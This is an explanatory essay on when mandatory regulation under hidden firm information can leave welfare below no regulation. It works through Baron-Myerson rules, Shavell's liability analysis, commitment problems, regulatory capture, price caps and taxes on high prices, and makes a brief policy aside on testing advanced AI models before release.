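# When mandatory regulation under incomplete information can leave welfare lower than no regulation

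## What it means for a rule to be worse than none

In economics, regulation under incomplete information means writing binding rules for firms that know more about themselves than the regulator does. For example, an electricity regulator caps a price without knowing what a kilowatt-hour costs the utility, or a safety agency sets one standard for factories whose hazards differ in ways that only their managers know. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, attribute this gap to the firm's greater resources, its daily running of production and its direct dealings with customers.

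Most theorists look for the best rule an authority can write despite incomplete information, as Baron and Myerson (1982) did for a single firm in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*. Economists less often ask whether a particular rule, such as one a legislature has just passed, is better than no rule. It can be worse, and determining when requires specifying who moves first, what counts as welfare, and what would happen without the rule.

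### Who knows what, and who moves when

Economists model regulation as a game with a fixed order of moves. In *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025), the regulator first commits to a rule. Chance then determines the firm's production cost. The firm learns its cost and posts a price under the rule, and consumers decide whether to buy. The regulator therefore has to commit without knowing the firm's cost and cannot change the rule later.

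A firm's private information is what it knows and the regulator does not. The content of that information, such as "low cost" or "dangerous plant", is the firm's *type*. Under incomplete information, the regulator knows which types are possible and has some idea how common each one is, but cannot tell which type it is facing. A *mandate* is a rule that every covered firm must obey or leave the market. One way a mandate can do damage is by making firms leave. If compliance costs a firm more than its whole profit, it leaves and its customers lose the product.

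Besides a firm's type, a regulator also cannot see its actions. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes hidden information from hidden action. Life insurance buyers have hidden information when they know better than the insurer how likely they are to die young, as they often do. A physician's diligence is a hidden action because the patient cannot check whether the physician is being as diligent as possible. A firm's cost and inherent risk are part of its type, while its effort and care are actions.

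A real firm's results usually reflect both its inherent circumstances and its manager's effort, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the economist's work for his Nobel prize, describes a model in which a firm's production cost equals its inherent cost minus the savings from the manager's effort. The regulator sees only the final cost. An audited cost of $100 could come from a firm that started at $105 and saved $5 with little trouble, or from one that started at $120 and worked hard to save $20. Similarly, a plant with no accidents may handle harmless materials, or it may handle lethal ones with great care, and a rule that suits one plant can be quite wrong for the other.

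### Counting gains and losses

A common yardstick for rules of this kind, with a term added for harm to outsiders, is

W = CS + αΠ − H

CS is consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Π is the firm's profit. H is *external harm*, which falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers and is not reflected in the price, such as illness downwind of a smelter. H is central to models of safety, but models of monopoly pricing mostly leave it out because the only problem they study is a price that is too high.

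The remaining symbol, α, is the *welfare weight*, the value the regulator places on a dollar of profit relative to a dollar of consumer surplus. It ranges from 0, where profit counts for nothing, to 1, where the regulator does not care who gets the money. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a regulator might choose a value below 1 because shareholders may be richer than customers, or because many shareholders may live in another jurisdiction.

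Whether a rule is worse than none can depend on α, the weight given to the firm's profit. Suppose a price cap gives consumers $10 million and costs the firm $13 million. The firm loses more than consumers gain because some worthwhile sales no longer happen. At α = 1 the cap lowers welfare by $3 million, and at α = 0.5 it raises welfare by $3.5 million. The cap is worse than no rule only if α is above about 0.77, so two people who agree on its effects can still disagree about whether it is worse than none.

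*Expected welfare* is W averaged over the types a firm may have, with each type weighted by its probability. Take a safety rule that adds 4 units of welfare when the firm is dangerous and subtracts 2 when it is safe. If one firm in five is dangerous, the expected effect is 0.8 − 1.6, a loss of 0.8. If half are dangerous, it is a gain of 1. The rule breaks even when one firm in three is dangerous. Whether it raises expected welfare therefore depends on how common dangerous firms are, which the regulator may have to guess. Mishra and Patil (2024), in *Undominated monopoly regulation*, point out that a regulator may lack confidence in such beliefs, or may fear criticism of them once the facts are known. They therefore study a test that needs no probabilities, in which one rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well for every type and strictly better for some type. Few policy disputes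 are likely to involve a rule that dominates the alternative, so the average is hard to avoid.

### What operates without the rule

"No regulation" means the outcome without the rule in question. Other laws still apply, and there are still several private reasons to be careful.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that firms would often make their products safer even without liability for defects, because sales may fall if the products hurt customers. Reputation works similarly over a longer period, and Arrow adds professional ethics, which training instils and formal punishment partly enforces. A firm with a good safety record also has a reason to publish it voluntarily, or to pay an outside auditor to confirm it, because buyers would otherwise assume the record was worse.

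Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, has the advantage of using the firm's own knowledge. A firm that knows it is dangerous expects larger claims and takes more care, without the regulator having to find out anything.

Each of these forces has gaps. Customers punish only the harm they notice, and they have little reason to punish harm to strangers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concedes that competition may do harm where buyers are poorly informed or where firms harm outsiders. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives two reasons why liability falls short. The harm may exceed everything the firm owns, or nobody may sue, perhaps because the damage is hard to trace or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. His examples include nuclear accidents and asbestos. Liability is also expensive.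 Polinsky and Shavell note that moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses.

A fair test of a mandate therefore compares it with this imperfect but working baseline. Comparing it with zero care overstates its benefits, while comparing it with a market of perfectly informed customers and fully solvent firms understates them.

### Four complaints about a rule

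People who call a rule bad may mean any of four things:

- It is worse than the ideal rule, which a regulator who knew every firm's type would write.
- It is worse than another feasible rule, which the same regulator could have written with the same knowledge.
- It is worse than no rule on average, across all the types a firm may have.
- It is worse than no rule for one particular type.

A mandate lowers expected welfare if its average effect on welfare is negative. Other complaints about a mandate are easier to establish, and people often present them as if they showed this.

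*Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) shows that a fully informed regulator would have a monopolist produce the socially best quantity and receive revenue that exactly covers its cost, so that consumers get the whole surplus. A regulator who has to guess the cost will generally fall short of that ideal, but the shortfall is not evidence for or against regulating.

A numerical example of Shavell's shows how much the four can differ. Many parties carry on a risky activity, and an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, with every thousand-dollar step equally common. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the distribution. Parties can spend money on care to make an accident less likely (his figures fit an accident probability of e^(−x/10) for x dollars of care). The social cost of each party is its spending on care plus its expected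 harm. Since the regulator cannot tell parties apart, it has to set one standard for all. If the standard were the only safeguard, the best choice would be $86.12 of care, which is the right amount for a party whose accident would cause the average harm of $55,000.

The table applies Shavell's formulas to two of his settings, with liability in force throughout. In the first, a party has assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued if it causes harm. In the second, the figures are $60,000 and 50%.

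| Social cost per party | Strong liability | Weak liability |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal care by every party | $94.62 | $94.62 |
| Liability, no standard | $94.73 | $99.44 |
| Liability plus the $86.12 standard | $95.79 | $96.13 |
| Lowest-risk party, no standard | $79.14 | $82.15 |
| Lowest-risk party, with the $86.12 standard | $87.94 | $87.94 |

The $86.12 standard is not ideal in either setting. Where liability is weak, it still saves society more than three dollars per party compared with no standard, even though it makes the lowest-risk party waste money, which raises society's cost for that party by almost six dollars. A careful small firm can therefore have a justified complaint about a rule that does good overall.

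Where liability is strong, the same standard costs about a dollar more per party than having no standard. It therefore lowers expected welfare, which is what "worse than none" means here. It isn't worse for every type, since the party with average harm does a few cents better under it. Shavell calculates, however, that the best standard to add to strong liability is $70, which affects only the parties who could do the least harm. By his formulas, it improves on liability alone by less than a cent. The $86.12 standard lowers welfare because it is the figure a regulator would choose if nothing else induced parties to take care.

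Shavell's own comparison is slightly different because he first considers a standard that *replaces* liability. He again finds that liability does better than regulation in the strong setting and worse in the weak one. He also ranks liability higher in an intermediate case, although his formulas put the two within a few cents of each other there. In general, he finds that regulation does better when liability is weak enough or parties are similar enough, and worse otherwise. He leaves out administrative costs, which he thinks tend to favour liability because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone.

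The numbers are invented, so they show only that the outcome is possible. It can also hold for a whole family of rules. Wei and Zou consider a regulator who may tax a monopolist's high prices but may not subsidise low ones, and they derive the exact condition under which no such tax improves on leaving the firm alone. The condition is easier to meet when buyers respond little to price and when high-cost firms are common, because taxes then greatly reduce sales while doing little to restrain prices.

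### Claims that an outsider can check

An obvious remedy for missing information is to require the firm to disclose it. Whether this works depends on whether the information is *verifiable*, meaning that an outsider can check whether a claim about it is true.

Someone selling a house may say that the roof is four years old, which the buyer can verify by asking for the roofer's invoice. The seller may also say that she knows of no defects. An inspector can look for defects, but nobody can verify what she knows, and a seller who has seen water in the cellar every spring can say the same thing. If the law required every seller to state that she knows of no defects, honest and dishonest sellers would both comply and buyers would learn very little.

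Much information can be checked, but only at great expense. Arrow gives the cost of verifying which terms apply as one reason real contracts are much simpler than theory suggests they should be. Similarly, a regulator that could in principle establish each firm's type may settle for a uniform requirement because that is all it can afford to enforce.

Developers of advanced AI models know more about them than any public authority does. They choose the training data and methods, can study a model long before outsiders have access to it, and decide how hard to look for dangerous behaviour. An authority enforcing rules that require tests before release has to act on evidence that comes largely from the developer. With access to the model, it can rerun a test and check the score, but it will find it much harder to check whether a developer who reports no dangerous behaviour made a serious effort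 to find any.

Shavell's analysis supports arguments both for and against a uniform rule for AI. If models differ greatly in risk and only their developers know which are riskier, a uniform rule will fit many of them badly. But liability is also weak if the worst accidents could cost far more than a developer owns, or if victims could not trace the harm to a particular model. In those cases, a crude rule may still be better than none.

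## Why an ideally designed rule cannot do harm

Shavell's $86.12 standard lowered welfare where liability was strong, but a regulator that chose as well as its limited knowledge allowed would not have picked it. In fact, a short argument shows that such a regulator cannot lower expected welfare at all:

1. Doing nothing is one of the regulator's options.
2. The regulator chooses the option with the highest expected welfare.
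3. Expected welfare under the chosen option is therefore at least as high as under no rule.

Poor information makes the regulator's best rule less effective, but the regulator can still choose to do nothing, so the average gain from the best rule is at worst zero. The rule may still harm a particular type.

### How the best rule works when costs are hidden

Baron and Myerson worked out the best rule for a monopolist whose costs the regulator cannot see. The regulator announces a price and a subsidy or tax for each cost the firm might report, and the firm then reports its cost. The regulator chooses this schedule to maximise expected welfare, subject to the constraints that the firm must not make a loss or gain by misreporting its cost.

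The regulator can ask a firm for its cost and act on the answer, and it loses nothing by considering only schedules under which the firm does best by reporting honestly. If a firm with a given cost would reach some outcome under another scheme, the regulator can promise it the same outcome in return for an honest report. This is the *revelation principle*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the principle to work by Gibbard in 1973 and credits Myerson with developing it in its most general form.

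One of these schedules gives the same result as no regulation. For each reported cost, the regulator can set the price that an unregulated monopolist with that cost would charge, with no subsidy or tax. No firm has a reason to lie, because an honest report gets it the price that maximizes its profit. The first premise therefore holds in this model.

However, the regulator has to let a low-cost firm earn a profit to get it to report its cost honestly. Armstrong and Sappington explain why using a firm with only two possible costs, and the following numbers illustrate their formulas. Suppose the firm's cost per unit is either $6 or $10, with equal probability, and buyers take 2,000 − 100p units at a price of p dollars. A regulator that knew the cost would set the price equal to it, so buyers would get 1,400 units at $6 or 1,000 units at $10. If the regulator has to ask, a $6 firm can claim a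 cost of $10, sell 1,000 units at that price and keep $4 on each. To get the truth, the regulator has to leave the low-cost firm at least the $4,000 it could make by lying, a profit called the *information rent*.

The regulator can reduce the rent by making the lie less attractive. Suppose it raises the price to $12 for a firm that reports a cost of $10, and taxes away the extra profit. At that price the firm sells only 800 units, so a low-cost firm that claims high costs saves $4 a unit on 800 units instead of 1,000, and the rent falls to $3,200. If the firm really has high costs, the higher price destroys $200 of surplus, because some buyers who value the product above its cost no longer buy it. If the firm has low costs, $800 moves from the firm to consumers, which is worth $400 at α = 1/2. Armstrong and Sappington's formula for the best high-cost price gives exactly $12. The price for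 the low-cost firm stays at $6, because no firm wants to claim lower costs than it has, so distorting that price would gain nothing.

With a continuous range of costs, the best price for a firm with cost c is

p(c) = c + (1 − α)F(c)/f(c)

F(c) is the probability that a firm's cost is c or lower, and f(c) is the density of firms at c. The second term comes from the same trade-off. A firm whose cost is one cent lower than another's can imitate it and save a cent on every unit, so its profit must be higher by at least that much. If the regulator has the firm with cost c produce one more unit, it must therefore leave more profit to every firm with a lower cost. Those firms make up a share F(c) of the total, and each dollar that consumers pay a firm lowers welfare by 1 − α. Dividing by f(c) spreads this loss over the firms that produce the extra unit. Wei and Zou describe the second term as a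 marginal cost to the regulator, on top of the firm's cost of production.

For some firms this combined cost is more than any buyer would pay. The regulator then shuts them down, even if customers value the product at more than it costs to make.

### A worked case

Suppose buyers take 1 − p units at price p. The firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it has no fixed cost. An unregulated monopolist with cost c charges (1 + c)/2, halfway between its cost and the highest price anyone would pay. Its profit is (1 − c)²/4, and consumer surplus is half of that. The average of (1 − c)² over all possible costs is 1/3.

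At α = 1, expected welfare without regulation is therefore 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8. If every firm charged its own cost, expected welfare would be 1/6, the most that even a fully informed regulator could achieve. The second term in the price formula vanishes at α = 1, so the best rule reaches this optimum even though the regulator cannot see costs. Armstrong and Sappington describe a simple way to do this, which Loeb and Magat proposed in 1979. The regulator pays the firm the whole consumer surplus at whatever price the firm sets. The firm then earns the total surplus, which it maximises by charging its cost. Consumers are left with nothing after paying the subsidy, but this does not lower welfare at α = 1, because profit counts as much as consumer surplus.

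At α = 1/2, the regulator counts profit at half the weight of consumer surplus, so it does want to limit the firm's profit. With evenly spread costs, F(c)/f(c) is c, so the best price is 1.5c. A firm with a cost above 2/3 would have to charge more than 1, which nobody would pay, so it shuts down. Expected welfare is 1/9, compared with 1/12 without regulation. The table adds the case α = 0 and the results when the regulator insists on prices equal to cost.

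| Expected welfare | No regulation | Price equal to cost | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1/24 | 0 | 1/12 |
| α = 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/9 |
| α = 1 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The middle column shows that a rule can do harm even when it sets exactly the right prices. When α is below 1/2, pricing at cost leaves welfare lower than no regulation, because the subsidies that induce firms to charge their true cost give them the entire surplus.

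A regulator that knew the firm's costs would achieve welfare of 1/6 at any α, since it could set the price equal to cost and leave the firm no profit. At α = 1/2, hidden information eliminates two thirds of the possible gain over no regulation, but it cannot turn the gain into a loss.

The rule can lower welfare for individual types. With the 1.5c rule, welfare is (1 − 1.5c)/3 for a firm that stays open, compared with (1 − c)²/4 without regulation. The rule is better when the cost is below about 0.58 and worse for the about 42% of types with higher costs. Without regulation, a firm with a cost of 0.8 would charge 0.9, sell 0.1 units and add 0.01 to weighted welfare, but under the rule it shuts down and adds nothing.

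The regulator closes this firm because keeping it open would add more to the cost of other firms' rents than it would gain. The first unit the firm sold would be worth 1 to the buyer and cost 0.8 to make, a gain of 0.2. But firms with lower costs could then pose as this one, and the regulator would have to give them extra rent, at a cost of 0.4.

A fixed cost leads to more closures. Mishra and Patil point out that Baron and Myerson's rule implicitly requires a firm to produce a minimum quantity to operate, which is the amount at which consumer surplus, before any subsidy or tax, would equal the fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 0.02 in the worked case, the minimum is 0.2 units, and the rule closes every firm whose cost per unit is above 0.53. Without regulation, firms with a cost per unit of up to about 0.72 would stay open.

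These closures do not contradict the no-harm argument, because the gains from lower-cost firms outweigh the losses from closures on average. But this holds only if the regulator and the conditions it works under match the model. Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, list some of the usual assumptions: the regulator and the firm deal with each other once, the regulator keeps its word, and nobody can monitor what the firm privately knows. The two premises of the no-harm argument depend on several such conditions.

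### Correct beliefs about costs

If the regulator is wrong about how common each type is, the rule it thinks is best may be worse than no rule. Suppose the regulator in the worked case sets prices of 1.5c because it believes costs run evenly from 0 to 1, when they actually run from 0.6 to 1. Expected welfare at α = 1/2 is then about 0.003, compared with 0.013 without regulation. With correct beliefs, the regulator would have set prices of 1.5c − 0.3 and reached 0.018. A smaller error can also wipe out the gain, since the 1.5c rule is no better than no regulation once the lowest true cost reaches about 0.4.

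The regulator may also be wrong about what the firm is hiding. *Toward a Synthesis* shows that small changes in the firm's private information can change the best rule considerably. If low running costs go with high fixed costs, and the fixed costs differ enough, the regulator should price the firm with low running costs below its cost per unit and leave the other firm's price undistorted. If the firm instead has private knowledge of demand, and each extra unit is cheaper to make than the last, the regulator may do best to set a single price and ignore what the firm knows.

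A regulator that distrusts its beliefs can choose more cautiously. Mishra and Patil consider one that is unsure which of several beliefs is right, where one belief is more pessimistic about costs than all the others. Its best protection against the worst case is the rule that would be optimal if the pessimistic belief were true. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in the published version of *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, look for the rule whose largest possible shortfall from the full-information result is smallest. Not regulating is also an option there, so the chosen rule's largest shortfall is no bigger than that of not regulating. But this guarantee covers only the worst case, and the average result could still be worse than without regulation.

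In the worked case, making the rule voluntary gives a stronger guarantee. Each firm chooses between the 1.5c schedule and staying unregulated. Firms with costs below about 0.21 join because the schedule subsidises them and they earn more under it. Their customers also gain, even after paying for the subsidy. The other firms stay out, and nothing changes for them or their customers. The voluntary scheme therefore does no harm for any type of firm, whatever the regulator believes about how common each type is. If costs are evenly distributed from 0 to 1, expected welfare is 0.100 under the voluntary scheme, compared with 0.083 under no regulation and 0.111 under the mandate. Making the schedule mandatory thus adds about 0.011 on average if the regulator is right about costs, but creates a risk of harm if the regulator is wrong.

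### The power to commit

Baron and Myerson's regulator keeps to its schedule even after the firm's report has revealed the firm's cost, although by then the regulator would prefer to change it. In the two-cost example, if the firm reports a cost of $6, the regulator would like to take back the $3,200 of rent. If the firm reports a cost of $10, the regulator would like to lower the price from $12 to $10, and the firm has no reason to object because it earns nothing either way.

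Regulators usually deal with the same firm for years. A firm that expects harsher terms after revealing a low cost has a reason to hide it, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this problem, and Armstrong and Sappington present a two-period version of their model. Suppose the firm whose cost is either $6 or $10 operates for two years that count equally. A regulator that can commit to future terms leaves the low-cost firm a rent of $3,200 a year, or $6,400 in all. If the regulator cannot commit, the firm knows that reporting honestly will lose it all of next year's rent. Lying would earn it $3,200 this year and $4,000 next year, when the regulator would believe its cost was $10 and lower the price to match. The regulator therefore has to offer $7,200 in the first year to get an honest report.

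That offer also attracts a firm with a unit cost of $10, which can claim a cost of $6, lose $4 on each of 1,400 units, collect the $7,200 and close at the end of the year with a profit of $1,600. Laffont and Tirole call this strategy "take the money and run". To prevent it, the regulator has to distort prices further or give up on fully separating the two types of firm. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that if a regulator cannot bind itself, welfare may be higher when it has no access to the information.

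All this makes regulation less effective, but regulation can be worse than none when a firm must invest before the regulator sets its price. Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build. Without regulation, the firm would earn $150 million from it after running costs, and buyers would gain $75 million. At α = 1/2, the plant would add $100 million to welfare. But once the plant exists, a regulator that maximises welfare will cut the price to the running cost and pay nothing towards construction. The firm foresees this and never builds. Each of the regulator's decisions would be the best available at the time, yet the outcome is worse than having no regulator. The first premise fails here because the regulator could not commit to doing nothing after the plant was built, so doing nothing was never an available option.

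In his Nobel lecture, Tirole (2018) explains that many kinds of regulation involve a trade-off between lower prices for users and a fair return to the firm. A regulator that cannot commit makes this trade-off after the firm has invested.

There are several ways to restrain a regulator, and Armstrong and Sappington discuss their drawbacks. A law can guarantee the firm a return on its assets, but then useless projects earn the same return as good ones. If the law covers only assets that prove useful, the regulator regains some of the discretion that caused the problem. A government can also appoint a regulator who values profit more than the government does. Or the firm can build its assets gradually and stop expanding if the regulator breaks its word. Gradual investment does little to protect a firm that has to spend everything at once, so the danger is probably greatest for large, indivisible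 projects.

### A regulator that serves the public

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Where he is right, the second premise fails. A captured regulator still picks the option it considers best, but the no-harm argument shows only that the rule is at least as good for the industry as no rule.

Baron and Myerson's rule lets such a regulator discreetly help the firm, because prices depend on the regulator's beliefs, which nobody can check. In the two-cost example, the regulator could claim to believe that only one firm in five has low costs. It would then set the high-cost firm's price at $10.50 instead of $12, and the low-cost firm's rent would rise from $3,200 to $3,800.

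Laffont and Tirole respond by designing the rule around a corruptible regulator. In the version of their model that Armstrong and Sappington present, a public-spirited government employs a regulator that cares only about its own income. When the firm has low costs, the regulator sometimes finds proof of it, which the firm would pay to suppress. If the price set for a high-cost firm is $12, suppression is worth $3,200 to the low-cost firm. Bribery is illegal, so the firm has to use indirect favours. If each dollar of benefit to the regulator costs the firm $1.25, the government can secure disclosure with a reward of $2,560. It should also set the price for a high-cost firm higher than it would if nobody could bribe the regulator, because a higher price reduces the low-cost firm's rent and therefore the bribe it would offer.

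If such rewards are too expensive, the government can ignore the regulator's evidence and apply Baron and Myerson's rule. Corruption then reduces the gain from regulation but does not leave welfare lower than it would be without regulation. This restores the no-harm argument only if the government serves the public. If the industry has also captured the legislature, nobody in the model has any reason to offer the reward.

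Safeguards against capture can also undermine other conditions. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a government might ban subsidies to regulated firms so that a firm that exaggerates its costs has to recover them through higher prices, which customers are more likely to notice than a payment out of taxes. But the ban also rules out the payments that Baron and Myerson's rule depends on. Similarly, long-term commitment reassures investors but lets a captured regulator lock in a bad policy for years.

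### The cost of running the rule

Unlike no regulation, a rule has administrative costs, because officials must enforce it and the firm must complete paperwork. In the worked case at α = 1/2, the best rule's advantage over no regulation is 1/36, or about 0.028, before these costs. If they exceed that amount, the rule is worse than no regulation.

In principle, the regulator can easily fix this by including these costs in its calculation and doing nothing where they exceed the gain. But it has to count all of them, including the cost of raising money for subsidies. Baron and Myerson leave this cost out, and in the worked case consumers pay the subsidies directly. If taxes fund them instead, taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar raised, because taxes discourage productive work. Armstrong and Sappington cite Laffont's suggestion that the extra loss per dollar raised is about 30 cents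 in developed countries and well over a dollar in less developed ones.

An extra loss of this size can determine whether the rule does harm. The 1.5c rule pays out more in subsidies to low-cost firms than it collects from high-cost ones, and the average difference is 1/27. If taxpayers cover this difference, the rule's advantage disappears once the extra loss reaches 75 cents per dollar. By Laffont's figures, the same rule would raise expected welfare in a rich country and lower it in a poor one, so a regulator in the poor country would do harm by copying the rule from abroad. A regulator that knew this would choose smaller subsidies.

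Some spending on administration pays for itself by producing information. Suppose an audit flags 80% of low-cost firms and, wrongly, 40% of high-cost ones. In the two-cost example, the regulator lets a firm that reports a cost of $10 charge $10. The regulator then pays the firm $4,000 if the audit does not flag it and fines it $6,000 if the audit does. A firm whose cost really is $10 breaks even on average. A firm whose cost is $6 but reports $10 would lose an average of $4,000 on the audit, which cancels its gain from lying. The rent disappears, and the regulator can set both prices equal to cost, even though the audit is often wrong.

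This works only if an honest firm is willing to risk a $6,000 fine and able to pay it. Armstrong and Sappington note that when fines have to be small, or when the firm dislikes risk enough, the rents and distorted prices return.

### Subsidies, learning and other firms

The no-harm argument for Baron and Myerson's rule also assumes that the regulator can subsidise and tax the firm without restriction. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study the same problem without subsidies or taxes and find conditions under which a price cap is the best available rule. The argument further assumes that the rule does not change what the firm knows, but a firm that has to disclose its test results may test less. Finally, the model has only one firm. With several, each firm's best response depends on what the others do, and the Royal Swedish Academy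 of Sciences warns that a scheme with an optimal equilibrium may also have worse ones in which the participants can get stuck.

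## Uniform price caps and safety standards when costs are hidden

Baron and Myerson's regulator pays low-cost firms to keep their prices low. Real regulators often cannot do this. Amador and Bagwell point out that many have no authority to tax firms or pay them subsidies. European Union law restricts state aid, and Wei and Zou mention a ferry company serving Corsica that had to pay back €220 million. Governments of poor countries may lack the money. A regulator that cannot pay firms often relies on a uniform rule, such as a single price cap or safety standard for all firms.

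The best uniform rule still cannot lower expected welfare, but it raises welfare less than a rule with subsidies does, and in some markets it doesn't raise it at all. In those markets, a cap or tax that changes what firms do cannot raise expected welfare and may lower it.

### Price caps

In Amador and Bagwell's model, which has no subsidies or taxes, the regulator can only decide which prices to allow. The firm then charges the most profitable of these prices, or closes if it would lose money at every one.

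If the regulator allowed low and high prices but forbade those in between, some firms that would have charged an in-between price would lower it, while others with slightly higher costs would raise it. If high costs are at least as common as low ones, the increases tend to do more damage than the reductions do good. Amador and Bagwell show that under conditions of this kind, the regulator does best to allow every price up to a cap. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (2026) describes such a cap as equivalent to a minimum output for any firm that operates.

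If no firm could close, the regulator would choose the cap that was right on average for the firms it affected. The firms with the highest costs would lose money under that cap. Because firms can close, the regulator must either raise the cap until the highest-cost firm breaks even or accept some closures.

The previous section's example, in which buyers take 1 − p units and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows how much welfare is lost when firms close. Without regulation, a firm with cost c charges (1 + c)/2, and expected welfare at α = 1 is 0.125.

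Suppose the regulator caps the price at 0.6. Firms with costs below 0.2 already charge less. Firms with costs between 0.2 and 0.6 cut their price to 0.6 and sell more, which adds 0.008 to expected welfare. Firms with costs above 0.6 close, which subtracts 0.008. At any cap p of 0.5 or more, the gain and the loss both equal (1 − p)³/8, so expected welfare stays at 1/8. Amador and Bagwell likewise find that the regulator in this case is indifferent between closing some firms and closing none.

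When the cap p is below 0.5, even a firm with no costs would charge more if it could, so every firm that stays open charges exactly p. A share p of firms stays open, and each sells 1 − p units. On average, a unit is worth (1 + p)/2 to its buyer and costs p/2 to make, so it adds 1/2 to welfare. Expected welfare is therefore p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.105 at a cap of 0.3 and 0.08 at a cap of 0.2. Welfare at the 0.2 cap is more than a third lower than in the unregulated market.

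These figures weight profit and consumer surplus equally. If only consumer surplus counts (α = 0), a cap of 1/3 is best and raises welfare from 0.042 to 0.074. The same cap cuts the firm's average profit from 0.083 to 0.037, so at α = 1 it lowers welfare from 0.125 to 0.111. At α = 0.7 it leaves welfare unchanged. A very low cap lowers welfare at any α because too few firms stay in the market. Caps lower welfare when set below about 0.10 at α = 0, below 0.26 at α = 1/2 and below 0.5 at α = 1.

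A price cap lowers welfare in this model only if it makes a firm close. A firm that stays open still charges at least its cost, so the extra units it sells are worth more to buyers than they cost to make. The lower price on its other units just transfers money from the firm to its buyers. A cap that lets even the firm with the highest costs stay open therefore doesn't lower welfare for any type, whatever the welfare weight.

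For example, suppose costs run from 0 to 0.5. A cap of 0.5 closes no firms, and at α = 1 it raises expected welfare from 0.219 to 0.25. A cap of 0.3 closes two firms in five and lowers expected welfare to 0.21. To know that a cap is safe, a regulator needs to know the highest cost a firm might have, but not how common each cost is.

Keeping every firm open is not always best, however, because closing a firm saves its fixed cost. Amador and Bagwell find that the best cap keeps every firm open if high costs are at least as common as low ones and consumer surplus grows no faster than in proportion to quantity. With linear demand, evenly spread costs, a positive fixed cost and α = 1, they find that the best cap closes some high-cost firms, unless a cap that kept them all open would already constrain every firm's price.

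### Taxing high prices

A price cap forbids every price above the limit, whether slightly or far above it. In Wei and Zou's model, the regulator can instead tax high prices and give the revenue to consumers. A cap is equivalent to a tax so heavy that no firm would charge more than the limit, so the best tax is always at least as good as the best cap.

In the worked case at α = 1, Wei and Zou's solution leaves prices up to about 0.464 untaxed and takes one cent for every cent above that. Firms with costs below about 0.196 charge 0.464. Firms with costs between 0.196 and 0.732 charge more and pay some tax, and only firms with higher costs close. A cap at 0.464 would close every firm with a cost above 0.464. Under the tax, those firms' buyers pay more than they would without regulation, but buyers from lower-cost firms pay less. Expected welfare is 0.131 under the tax, compared with 0.125 without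 regulation.

The table compares the best rule of each kind in this case.

| Expected welfare | No regulation | Best price cap | Best tax on high prices | Best rule with subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| α = 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| α = 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.167 |

A regulator that cares only about consumers loses little if it cannot pay subsidies, because it would rather not give firms money. At α = 1, however, subsidies are a costless way to get firms to sell more, so a regulator that cannot pay them forgoes most of the possible gain.

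Wei and Zou's exact condition for leaving the firm alone is that the expression

[P(q(c)) − c]f(c) − (1 − α)F(c)

does not decrease as c rises, over all the costs at which an unregulated firm would operate. Here q(c) is the quantity that an unregulated firm with cost c would sell, and P(q(c)) is the price it would charge. As in Baron and Myerson's price formula, f(c) is the density of firms at cost c and F(c) the share with that cost or less.

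The first bracket is the firm's markup, which is also what society would gain if the firm sold one more unit. Multiplying by f(c) weights this gain by how common firms with cost c are. The last term is the cost of the extra rent for lower-cost firms. The whole expression is the net value of one more unit from firms with cost c.

A regulator without subsidies can get a low-cost firm to sell more only by making high prices less profitable. Firms with higher costs need those prices, so they sell less. Near the unregulated outcome, each extra unit from firms at one cost level means at least one unit less from firms with higher costs. The regulator should do nothing if the units lost are worth at least as much as the units gained, which is why the value of a unit must not fall with cost.

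Whether this holds depends heavily on the shape of demand. With linear demand, as in the worked case, the markup is (1 − c)/2, which shrinks as costs rise because a high-cost firm already charges close to the most anyone would pay. With evenly spread costs, the expression falls at every welfare weight, so some tax always helps. Wei and Zou reach the same conclusion for many other common cost distributions.

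Demand can instead have a constant elasticity η, so that a 1% higher price always reduces sales by about η%. A monopolist with cost c then adds the same percentage to its cost whatever that cost is, and its markup is c/(η − 1). With η = 2, a firm with a cost of 0.2 charges 0.4 and a firm with a cost of 0.8 charges 1.6. The high-cost firm has the larger markup, so more value is lost when it sells one unit less, and a tax would reduce its sales further.

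With evenly spread costs, the condition for leaving such a market alone is 1/(η − 1) ≥ 1 − α. At η = 2 it holds for every welfare weight α, and at η = 5 only if α is at least 0.75. Where it holds, any binding tax or cap lowers welfare.

Amador and Bagwell find that a binding cap is optimal with constant-elasticity demand and evenly spread costs, which seems to contradict this. But they assume that even the highest-cost firm would make a profit without regulation, so a cap can reduce that profit without closing any firm. Wei and Zou assume in their proof that the highest-cost firm in business just breaks even. Their case for leaving the firm unregulated therefore applies where the highest-cost firms would close if forced to lower their prices at all.

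### A safety standard with two compliance costs

A price cap mostly transfers money from firms to buyers, but a safety standard requires firms to spend money on compliance. A standard can therefore reduce welfare even if every firm stays open.

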